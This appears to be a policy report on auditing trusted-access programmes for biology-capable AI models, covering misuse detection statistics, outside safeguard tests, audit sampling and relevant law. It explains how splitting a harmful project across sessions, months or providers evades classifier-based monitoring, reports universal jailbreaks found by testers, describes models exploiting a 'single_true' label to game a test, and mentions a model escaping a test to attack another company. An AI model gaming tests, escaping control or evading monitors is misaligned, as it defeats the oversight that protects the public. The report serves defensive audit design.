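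Suppose someone splits a harmful project into 40 sessions, each so ordinary that the classifier has a 1% chance of flagging it, the same as for harmless work. The chance that at least one session is flagged is about one in three. That flag would be among 10,000 false ones, and a reviewer who reads only that session would probably clear it.

Reviewing users instead of sessions improves the odds of catching misuse. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 people with 100 sessions each, and OpenAI examines anyone with at least five flags. About 34 harmless users would reach five by chance, while a user whose sessions each had a 10% chance of being flagged would have about a 98% chance of reaching five. But reading all 3,400 of those 34 users' sessions would take 850 hours at the same pace, far more than the 127 hours left after the second review stage.

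The real number of harmless users above the threshold would be higher, because false alarms are not spread randomly across users. A virologist may trigger one every week by doing her job. Knowing a user's approved use helps more here than in the review of single sessions, because it can explain why that person's flags keep recurring.

Short retention greatly weakens this method. If the attacker spreads the 100 sessions evenly over five months, a 30-day log contains only about 20 of them, and the chance of finding five flags in it falls from 98% to about 4%. OpenAI's 30-day logs include classifier outputs. Keeping only a count of each user's flags for a year would restore much of the lost detection power and reveal very little confidential research. Staff could not read the old text, but they would know whom to ask and whose future sessions to examine.

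The count would cover only one company's records, so if someone put half their questions to a competitor's model, each company would record only half the flags.

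## How to audit an access programme

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the programme against stated criteria, with access to its records. Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models and attacked their safeguards, but none appears to have published a similar check of its access programme. An audit would cover whom OpenAI admits, how its reviewers respond to a suspicious session, and how long a former employee's login keeps working. Auditors already have methods for all of this, but they would need the developer's cooperation, or a law compelling it, because the developer and its customers hold nearly all the evidence.

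### Tests of the models and their safeguards

SecureBio studied GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026, before its release. It gave the model four sets of difficult biology questions and three sets of longer tasks, which included programming a laboratory robot and designing proteins. SecureBio's scientists also questioned a variant without trained refusals. OpenAI switched off its biology filters throughout, so the study measured what the model could do, which may be more than an ordinary customer would get.

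GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four sets of questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Approved laboratories employ many such people. SecureBio also found that a human still had to guide the model because its judgement was limited.

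After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases in an internal test. The two results are compatible, because the prompts differed and OpenAI may permit some requests that SecureBio counts as high-risk. But the card's summary of SecureBio's work omits the BioTIER result, perhaps because SecureBio ran that test later. Someone who read only the card would therefore have a more favourable impression of the safeguards.

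The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked the same model's safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI let it read the exact wording of the safety policies and the automated monitor's reasoning, and showed it how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In every round before launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards on many different requests) in cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it knew about, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The card gives no UK AISI result for biology.

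Less information is available from UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Rosalind Biodefense that it had worked closely with both bodies to strengthen biosecurity, but this statement describes cooperation rather than test results.

All these testers depended on OpenAI for time and access. SecureBio (2026) had GPT-5.5 for eight days in April. UK AISI could not finish part of its work on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI, and up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

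### How a test setting changes a score

SecureBio's World Class Bio test covers niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. Infobae reports that an October correction lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2% because only Astra had web access. This widened the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 67.6%, from 6.0 points to 8.4. SecureBio collected the original scores with OpenAI's production classifiers off, and the scores left out any questions a model refused. A reader who missed either detail could easily misread the scores.

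The choice of tasks also affects the score. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original performance when it rebuilt published biological AI tools. The card for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 69% in a comparison that used six of these tasks. Without the task lists, readers could not tell whether the model had got worse or the tasks had changed.

Some problems appear only in the records of a test. In its protein-binding test, OpenAI gave models five candidates without telling them that only one worked. It later read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of its models had inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. An outsider who saw only the scores would probably never have found the leak.

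*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Developers would disclose what they tested, how they tested it and how the results informed their decisions. A report on an access programme needs the same detail. For example, a 90% detection rate means little unless readers know whether the reviewers expected a test and whether they could read the customer's conversations.

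### No published inspection of admissions, logs or revocations

In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI describes its checks on applicants, the controls it requires of customers, its monitoring and its power to revoke access, but no outside check of any of these. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan. Someone may have inspected the programme privately, for the company or for a government, but there is no public report of an inspection. The outside tests of models and filters can't replace an outside check of the programme, because a model could do well on all of them even if OpenAI had approved a fake laboratory.

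A SOC 2 report, which business customers often request from software companies, doesn't fill this gap either. An accounting firm writes the report after testing a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

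Such a report can be good evidence that a developer protects a drug company's prompts from theft. The accountant might pick 25 people who had left the developer and check that each lost access to its systems. But the criteria don't require the accountant to judge whether a customer has an honest reason to study a toxin, or whether the developer should have closed an account sooner, so the report could be favourable even if a customer were a fake vaccine company. A developer could reasonably start by asking the accountant to test extra criteria on admitting customers and revoking their access, but the accountant would need a biologist's help to assess the research.

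### Claims, admission files and users

The auditor first turns the developer's promises into statements that could be shown to be false. "Strong governance" is too vague to test, but an auditor can check whether every customer removes departed staff's access within two working days. The table does this for some of OpenAI's claims about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, using criteria invented for this report.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible criterion |
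|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, use case and governance | Admission files | Every file contains the checks and a reason for the decision |
| Customers remove users who no longer need access | Staff and account records | Removal within two working days |
| OpenAI's monitoring can detect use that doesn't fit the approved purpose | Marked test sessions | Nine in ten flagged within a week |
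| OpenAI can narrow or revoke access | Records of past cases | Every serious case has a dated decision and a reason |

The auditor and the developer should agree on the criteria before anyone examines the records. OpenAI's risk tests show how easily criteria can change. Between the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lowered the level of concern in the protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raised it in the DNA design test from 80% to 90%, citing a survey of 20 experts. The models scored far below all of these levels, so the changes did not affect the outcome. But if an audit's results were close, a developer that could revise the criteria afterwards could turn a failure into a pass.

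Next, the auditor draws admission files at random from a list of every application, because a developer that picked the files could leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor can test whether the list is complete by comparing it with billing records or active workspaces, and should report any organisation that has a workspace but no file. In each file, the auditor looks for the identity and business checks, the approved use and the reviewer's reasoning, and repeats some of the checks from scratch.

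The sample of applications should include rejections. If OpenAI rejected a small foreign institute but approved an American company that gave nearly the same answers, its reviewers may be relying too much on reputation. The auditor can also check whether a rejected applicant later got access under another name or through an approved customer's workspace.

The auditor then traces users from approval to removal. For each active account, the auditor asks the customer who the user is, who approved them and why they need the model. This can reveal users the customer doesn't recognise. The auditor also uses the customer's personnel records to identify people who left or changed jobs, and checks when each lost access. This can reveal forgotten logins, such as that of a scientist who left on 3 March and could still sign in on 14 April, 42 days later.

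API traffic is harder to trace because many people may use one connection. OpenAI lets customers with many end users attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that OpenAI can link activity to a particular person. The auditor could check how many approved API customers do this.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor examines n randomly chosen files and finds no failures. If a share p of all the files is faulty, each chosen file has a 1 − p chance of being sound, and the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

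p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor checks a random sample of n cases and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound rises quickly if the auditor finds even one failure.

| Files sampled | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
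| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The bound applies only to the group the auditor sampled. If 60 clean files come equally from the Research and Discovery tiers, the bound for each tier is 9.5%. The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. If a programme had only 100 customers and the auditor found no failures in 60 files, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most three of the 100 were faulty. For a programme that small, examining every file may be simpler.

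A random sample with no problems is weak evidence that a programme has no determined insider. Suppose 10,000 people have access and one of them wants to build a weapon. A random sample of 300 users has a 3% chance of including that person, and the auditor would have to sample 9,500 to raise the chance to 95%. Even if the sample included the insider, the records would probably look fine, because the insider has a real job, a valid login and a manager who approved the access. Sampling measures how often the access process fails, but an insider can get through even when the process works as intended.

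The auditor can add a targeted sample, such as every laboratory approved to study dangerous viruses and every customer with a new owner. This makes the auditor more likely to check the riskiest accounts, but the auditor needs to report these results separately because the formula works only for random samples.

### Test applications and marked sessions

The auditor can learn more about the reviewers by sending them applications they don't know are tests, much as Esvelt's team did with DNA suppliers. A few senior people at the developer must consent in advance. Without their consent, the auditor would be lying on a form that requires accurate answers, and a false identity could be illegal. It would be safer to register a real company, use real employees with their own identification, and put the flaws in the research plan or safety arrangements.

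Some of the auditor's test applications should deserve approval. A reviewer who rejects everyone would catch every flawed application, so the auditor also needs to know how often the developer turns away sound but little-known laboratories. Once the developer decides, the auditor ends the test without using the model.

Audit samples will usually be small. If a developer approves 3 of 20 flawed applications, its estimated failure rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. This result shows that the developer has a problem, but it is too imprecise to rank the developer against a competitor.

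Auditors can use marked test sessions to measure what happens after a user is approved. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would slow the attacker down. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, so how quickly an attacker is banned matters more.

The auditor arranges for a few approved accounts to be used in ways that look suspicious but aren't dangerous. A tester might use an account approved for cancer imaging to ask textbook questions about growing viruses, sign in to an account from an unexpected country, or spread a series of odd but harmless questions over several weeks. Before the test, the auditor gives a neutral third party a sealed list of the test sessions, so that nobody can later dispute which ones were tests. The reviewers must not be able to see which sessions are tests.

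For each session, the auditor records when a classifier flagged it, when a person reviewed it, when the developer contacted the customer and when the developer restricted access. The slowest cases matter as well as the average, because one response could take three weeks even if the typical response takes four hours. If OpenAI flagged 28 of 40 sessions, the detection rate would be 70%, with a confidence interval from a little over 50% to a little over 80%. The auditor should repeat the test with customers under different data arrangements, because OpenAI's staff can't read some customers' conversations.

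These test sessions can show whether the developer notices stolen logins and unapproved research, but not how it would respond to a real request for weapons help. The auditor could test that by submitting questions from the developer's existing private tests and suppressing the model's answers. A skilled insider would still be harder to catch than either kind of test session.

### Actual use, interviews and publication

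To check whether customers use the model as approved, two biologists independently read a random sample of conversations alongside each customer's application. They sort the conversations into those that fit the approved purpose, those that don't and those they can't classify. A large number they can't classify would suggest that the approvals are too vague to enforce. If the biologists often disagree, the developer's reviewers probably would too.

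Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. The auditor should speak to customers without the developer present and ask whether they have ever delayed reporting a problem for fear of losing access. A customer that did report a change can describe what happened next. The person named as the insider-threat lead should at least know they hold the role. Rejected applicants and former customers are also worth interviewing, because they have less reason to please the developer.

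The published report should state the number of applications, rejections and revocations, the sample sizes, every type of failure, and which records the developer refused to provide. It should also include the developer's reply and the dates by which it will fix each problem, so that the auditor can then test the fixes. Select-agent inspectors can visit a laboratory without notice, and an auditor could arrange to visit the developer's reviewers in the same way.

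### What laws and pledges would cover

Many rules for advanced AI apply to a developer's general safety framework, the document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks. These rules cover an access programme only to the extent that the framework describes it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91), and can evaluate a model with help from independent experts (Article 92). It has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act has no separate rules for trusted access, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer that relies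 on vetting to control biological risk would struggle to argue that its admission records were irrelevant. However, the Commission may never ask for them, and the Act does not require regular audits of access programmes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Misuse by an approved customer might lead to such a report, but neither duty gives an auditor access to the admission files. The same question of auditor access applies to Illinois SB 315. An audit that compares a developer's conduct with its published framework covers admissions and revocations only if the framework includes commitments about them. This gives developers a reason to put their detailed access rules on a help page instead of in the framework.

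Two California bills focus more on who does the auditing. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers' efforts to reduce severe risks. It would cover access programmes if a certifying body included vetting in its standards. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This would make auditors easier to judge, but would not require developers to hire one for their access programmes.

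On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Customer vetting could count as an internal control, but the accord as reported concerns a company's general controls, so auditors would examine access programmes only if the signatories asked them to.

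### Independence, confidentiality and who pays

The principles SecureBio has published for its model tests would also suit access audits. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. It chooses its own methods and controls its conclusions. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

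The evaluator sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It discloses whether the company paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. These rules help, but a developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling access to its next model. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might get less time with that model, or none. An auditor with a contract for several years would have less to fear, especially if the developer had to give public reasons for ending it early.

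An access auditor would face conflicts of interest that a model tester may not. A university biologist who reviews admission files might work for an institution that wants access to GPT-Rosalind, or might be asked to judge a rival's research. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Similarly, an access auditor should keep its test applications secret and change them every year.

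Confidentiality is a stronger objection to an access audit than to a model test, because the auditor would read customers' unpublished research and the names of rejected applicants. The auditor could read the files on the developer's or customer's systems without taking copies, and publish only totals. The detection rules also need protection, because if the public report revealed, for example, that OpenAI investigates a user after five flags, an attacker would know to stop at four. A fuller version of the report could go to a government body entitled to see it.

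Customers would have to agree to all this. OpenAI could add an audit clause to its existing terms, but it would be fairer to tell applicants about audits before they apply.

The cost would be modest for a large developer. An auditor might spend 180 hours on 60 admission files, 60 hours on tracing users, 200 hours on 20 test applications, 160 hours on 40 marked sessions and 60 hours on interviews. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, those 660 hours would cost about $200,000. This excludes the biologists' review of actual use and the writing of the report.

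The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire and pay the auditor, as companies do for SOC 2 reports, but an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. Charging customers would be a poor alternative, because a fee that a drug company would barely notice could exclude a university laboratory. The small non-profits that host biological design models would probably need a government or a foundation to pay for their audits.

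## Whether access rules can be judged as part of the product

An auditor might find that OpenAI vets its customers well. That finding bears on the safety of GPT-Rosalind only if the assessment covers the model together with its admission rules, monitoring and contract, rather than the model alone. In that broader assessment, careless vetting is a safety fault, just as it is a fault if the model fails to refuse a harmful request.

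The question arises only when a developer gives restricted access as a reason why a release is safe. In effect, OpenAI claims that a model with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's abilities, used by these organisations under these controls, poses an acceptably low risk of severe harm. Tests of ability can support only the part of that claim about what the model can do. The arguments below favour assessing the whole claim together, provided that the assessor also reports the model's abilities separately.

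### The case for judging them together

OpenAI's safety finding covers the safeguards as well as the model. In the June system card, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group approved the "safeguards plan for this release" and found that the plan sufficiently mitigated the risks. The company had already rated the model High in biology, so the release depended on the plan, whose main element was trusted access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test of whether each frontier model's combined protections are sufficient for its "capabilities and access".

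An assessor who considers only the model must either object to every High model, even one that only three government laboratories can use, or leave the developer's main safety claim unexamined. A sceptic could reply that an assessor need not accept a developer's description of its own product. A company that wants to sell a dangerous model does have an obvious reason to present its customer list as a safety feature, but ignoring the access rules does not help with this.

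Developers can also sell identical weights under different rules, as OpenAI reportedly does with GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra. A test of the weights would give the same result for both products, although they refuse different requests and are available to different people.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much results can vary for a single checkpoint. One early variant refused 2.1% of requests about evading DNA screening, compared with 100% for the variants with full production safeguards. It sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but a user might have been able to apply the same help to the dangerous sequence. A variant with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test.

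These results suggest that assessors should test a model's technical safeguards, which they can do without reading application forms. However, the admission rules determine who gets which configuration. SecureBio notes that a developer may switch off classifiers for trusted access, so it considers refusals within the model an important layer. A weak result without classifiers matters much more if hundreds of laboratories can use that configuration than if nobody outside the company can.

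### Hidden evidence, changing terms and careless customers

Outsiders can test a public model but can't observe how OpenAI reviews applications for access. Judging the model and its access rules together might therefore mix measured results with unverified promises and give the promises more credibility than they deserve.

This is a good reason to withhold a favourable verdict, but not to leave access out of the assessment. If a developer relies on vetting but provides no evidence that it works, the assessor can report that the developer has not supported its safety claim. The developer can then decide whether to provide some.

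On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, more access to its internal work. The newsletter TheZvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what they are studying, the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

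The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they will not show whether OpenAI approved the right laboratories. TheZvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. But a company that lets outsiders examine unreleased models would struggle to argue that no outsider could safely read its admission files.

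A developer can also change its terms on notice, so a verdict on them from June may be out of date by September. A government can change access even faster. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release because of a directive barring foreign nationals from using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

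Models also change quickly, but evaluators still test them. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and received updated variants on 6 November, all before the public release on 17 November. To account for the changes, it stated which variant each result described. Someone assessing access rules could likewise attach a dated copy of the terms to the verdict and list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new class of customer or permission to build the model into outside products.

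The objection still partly holds, because a developer usually gives a new model a new name but can relax an access rule without outsiders noticing. A joint verdict on a model and its access rules therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer has to agree to report any changes it makes before then.

Customers choose most of the users, remove people who leave and report stolen logins, so the same service may be well protected at one laboratory and poorly protected at another. An assessor can still judge the controls the developer requires, how it checks them and what it does when they fail, and can estimate from a sample of customers how often they fail. But the result describes the programme as a whole, so a particular laboratory would be wrong to present it as proof of its own security.

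### When good vetting hides a dangerous model

A more serious fault of a single combined score is that it could rate two releases as equally safe even though one model is more useful to attackers. Suppose an attacker who gets access to model A has a 0.1% chance of succeeding because of the model, and 10 attackers get through its developer's vetting. With model B the chance is 1%, but its developer vets more strictly and only one attacker gets through. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 in both cases, so the two releases would get the same score.

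Now suppose stolen passwords let 20 more attackers into each programme. The expected number rises to 0.03 for model A and to 0.21 for model B, seven times as many. The combined score did not show how much model B's safety depended on vetting. If someone stole the weights, the vetting would offer no protection.

The numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones for biology with much confidence. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that published a version of TIME's article on restricted models, reports Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that people are known to want and to carry out cyberattacks, but that there is no comparable data on biological risks. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that it is easy to measure whether a model poses a cyber threat, because testers can see whether it breaks into existing systems. The article adds that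 biological research takes longer than a cyberattack and has many stages.

The remedy is to publish two findings, one on what the model can do with its safeguards removed and one on whether the release as a whole is safe enough. A developer could cite good vetting to support the second finding but not to improve the first. OpenAI's framework already limits how far a developer can rely on vetting, because it requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, before there are any customers to vet.

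Separate findings would also show which danger the vetting addresses, since a review of a laboratory's biology does little about GPT-Rosalind-6's cyber abilities.

### Who should decide on admission

People who agree that access rules belong in a safety assessment can still disagree about who should set them. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting their models voluntarily. In TIME's article of 24 April, reprinted by Jaano Junction, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the practice as a way to "make more capable systems available sooner to verified users" while managing the risk.

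Three other people quoted in the article wanted the government to be involved. One, Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, said, "I think the federal government has a role to play." Another, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, thought developers were restricting their best models because they were genuinely worried about what the models could do. But according to Vesti.bg, he also said that the government had a strong interest in managing the matter and that he could not see how to avoid its involvement.

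Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to the companies having this authority at all. He compared their decisions with the regulation of drinking water, where the government, not the polluter, decides how much toxic material is allowed. He said the separation of powers is what matters, even if people can argue about whether the government does this well.

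Leahy's comparison with water regulation is persuasive about who should set the acceptable level of risk. It is less helpful for deciding who gets access, because a water regulator sets a limit and tests the water but doesn't choose who may drink it. The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer precedent, since its officials approve individual laboratories and the people who work with dangerous pathogens.

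Two months later, the American government did choose a model's users. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, because of concern about cybersecurity. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order setting up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary.

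The episode partly supports both sides. Government officials may know of foreign threats that a company does not, but outsiders could not judge the choices because OpenAI had not named any approved customers. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said that practically nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the separate action that had led Anthropic to shut down Fable. Government approval would therefore need published criteria and outside checks as much as company approval does.

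Wildeford raised a related problem in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), he argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how its threshold worked. His complaint concerned cybersecurity, but in its biology programme too, OpenAI writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and chooses who may use the model. If outsiders checked only who was admitted, OpenAI would still control the first two decisions.

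### Model, system and product in European law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, regardless of how the developer places it on the market, so restricting access to a few customers does not take a model out of that category. Access matters when the developer has to show that it has reduced the risks, because the EU's code of practice lists vetted API access as a possible safety measure. This division resembles the two separate findings proposed above.

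The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation after someone has been hurt. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and "product" now expressly includes software. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the original proposal, lists AI systems as an example of software and describes the liability as no-fault, meaning that an injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless.

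The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it covers a product that first reaches the European market on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) introduced this wording on 7 May, replacing the original "after 9 December 2026", which is often still given as the start date. Member states must also put the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

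If OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-Rosalind to a European customer before that date, the new rules would normally not apply to that version. A later update could change this, because a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market when it is modified, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that made a model refuse far fewer dangerous requests might count as substantial. Giving a new group of customers access would be less likely to count, even if it increased the risk just as much, because the software would stay the same.

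Misuse by a third party does not by itself make the developer liable. Suppose an attacker uses a stolen account to get help with a weapon and injures people. The victims would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect helped to cause their injuries. If they succeeded, Article 13 would prevent the developer from reducing what it owed them on the grounds that the attacker also caused the harm. If the product was not defective, they would have no claim against the developer under the directive, although other national laws might give them one.

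The outcome could then depend on whether poor vetting makes a model defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that restricts a model because criminals might misuse it would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. If it cited its vetting to justify the lack of real-time blocking, a court would have good reason to ask whether the vetting worked.

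The directive does not settle whether vetting is part of the product. It counts a "related service" as a component, but only if the service is digital and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A login system might qualify. A person who reads application forms probably would not, and neither would a monitor whose removal leaves the model working normally. A court could still consider vetting among the circumstances, so the directive permits, but does not require, something close to a joint assessment of the model and its vetting.

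It also gives victims a way to obtain evidence that outsiders can't normally see. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include admission files and monitoring records, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can rebut this. But this happens only after an injury, and OpenAI may have deleted its ordinary logs by then.

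A contract also cannot limit the developer's liability to an injured person. The indemnity in OpenAI's terms for biology research might let the company recover money from a careless customer, but it would not reduce a victim's claim against OpenAI.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury and certain losses of property or data, so a drug company could not use it to claim for a ruined experiment. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes many university design models. The directive is therefore more likely to cover a commercial model with vetted users than a free one that anybody can download.

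### Six questions for each programme

The table compares what is known about the developers' programmes. "Unknown" means the answer could be yes or no, and the company may have published it elsewhere. The evidence is most complete for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

| Question | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Mythos for biology (Anthropic) | AI co-scientist (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer publish admission criteria? | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, the same ones | None in the launch announcements for Mythos 5 and 5.1; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
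| Does it publish counts of admissions and refusals? | None in the system card | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did anyone test the version that customers get? | Partly: OpenAI tested its abilities but published no measure of how reliably it refuses malicious requests | Partly: OpenAI measured refusals on one test but ran another in a setting customers don't get | Unknown: published tests of Mythos 5.1 used a version without safeguards | Unknown |
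| Does it describe its monitoring? | Yes, in general terms | Partly | Partly: data retention and staff access | Partly: automatic checks as of 2025 |
| Does it report how often it revokes access? | No figures in the system card | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has an outsider checked the access programme? | None described in the system card; private checks unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

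The programmes differ most in what their developers explain beforehand. OpenAI tells applicants in broad terms what it expects of them. Anthropic says less about how it admits users but is more specific about how long it keeps Mythos conversations and which employees may read them. Google's published checks cover research goals and hypotheses, not users.

For all four, there is no known public count of rejected applicants or revoked accounts, and no known outside check of admissions. This would limit any joint assessment made now. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an assessor could report with reasonable confidence that the model has High capability in biology. To judge the claim that trusted access makes the release safe enough, the assessor would have a description of the safeguards but almost no evidence of how well they work.
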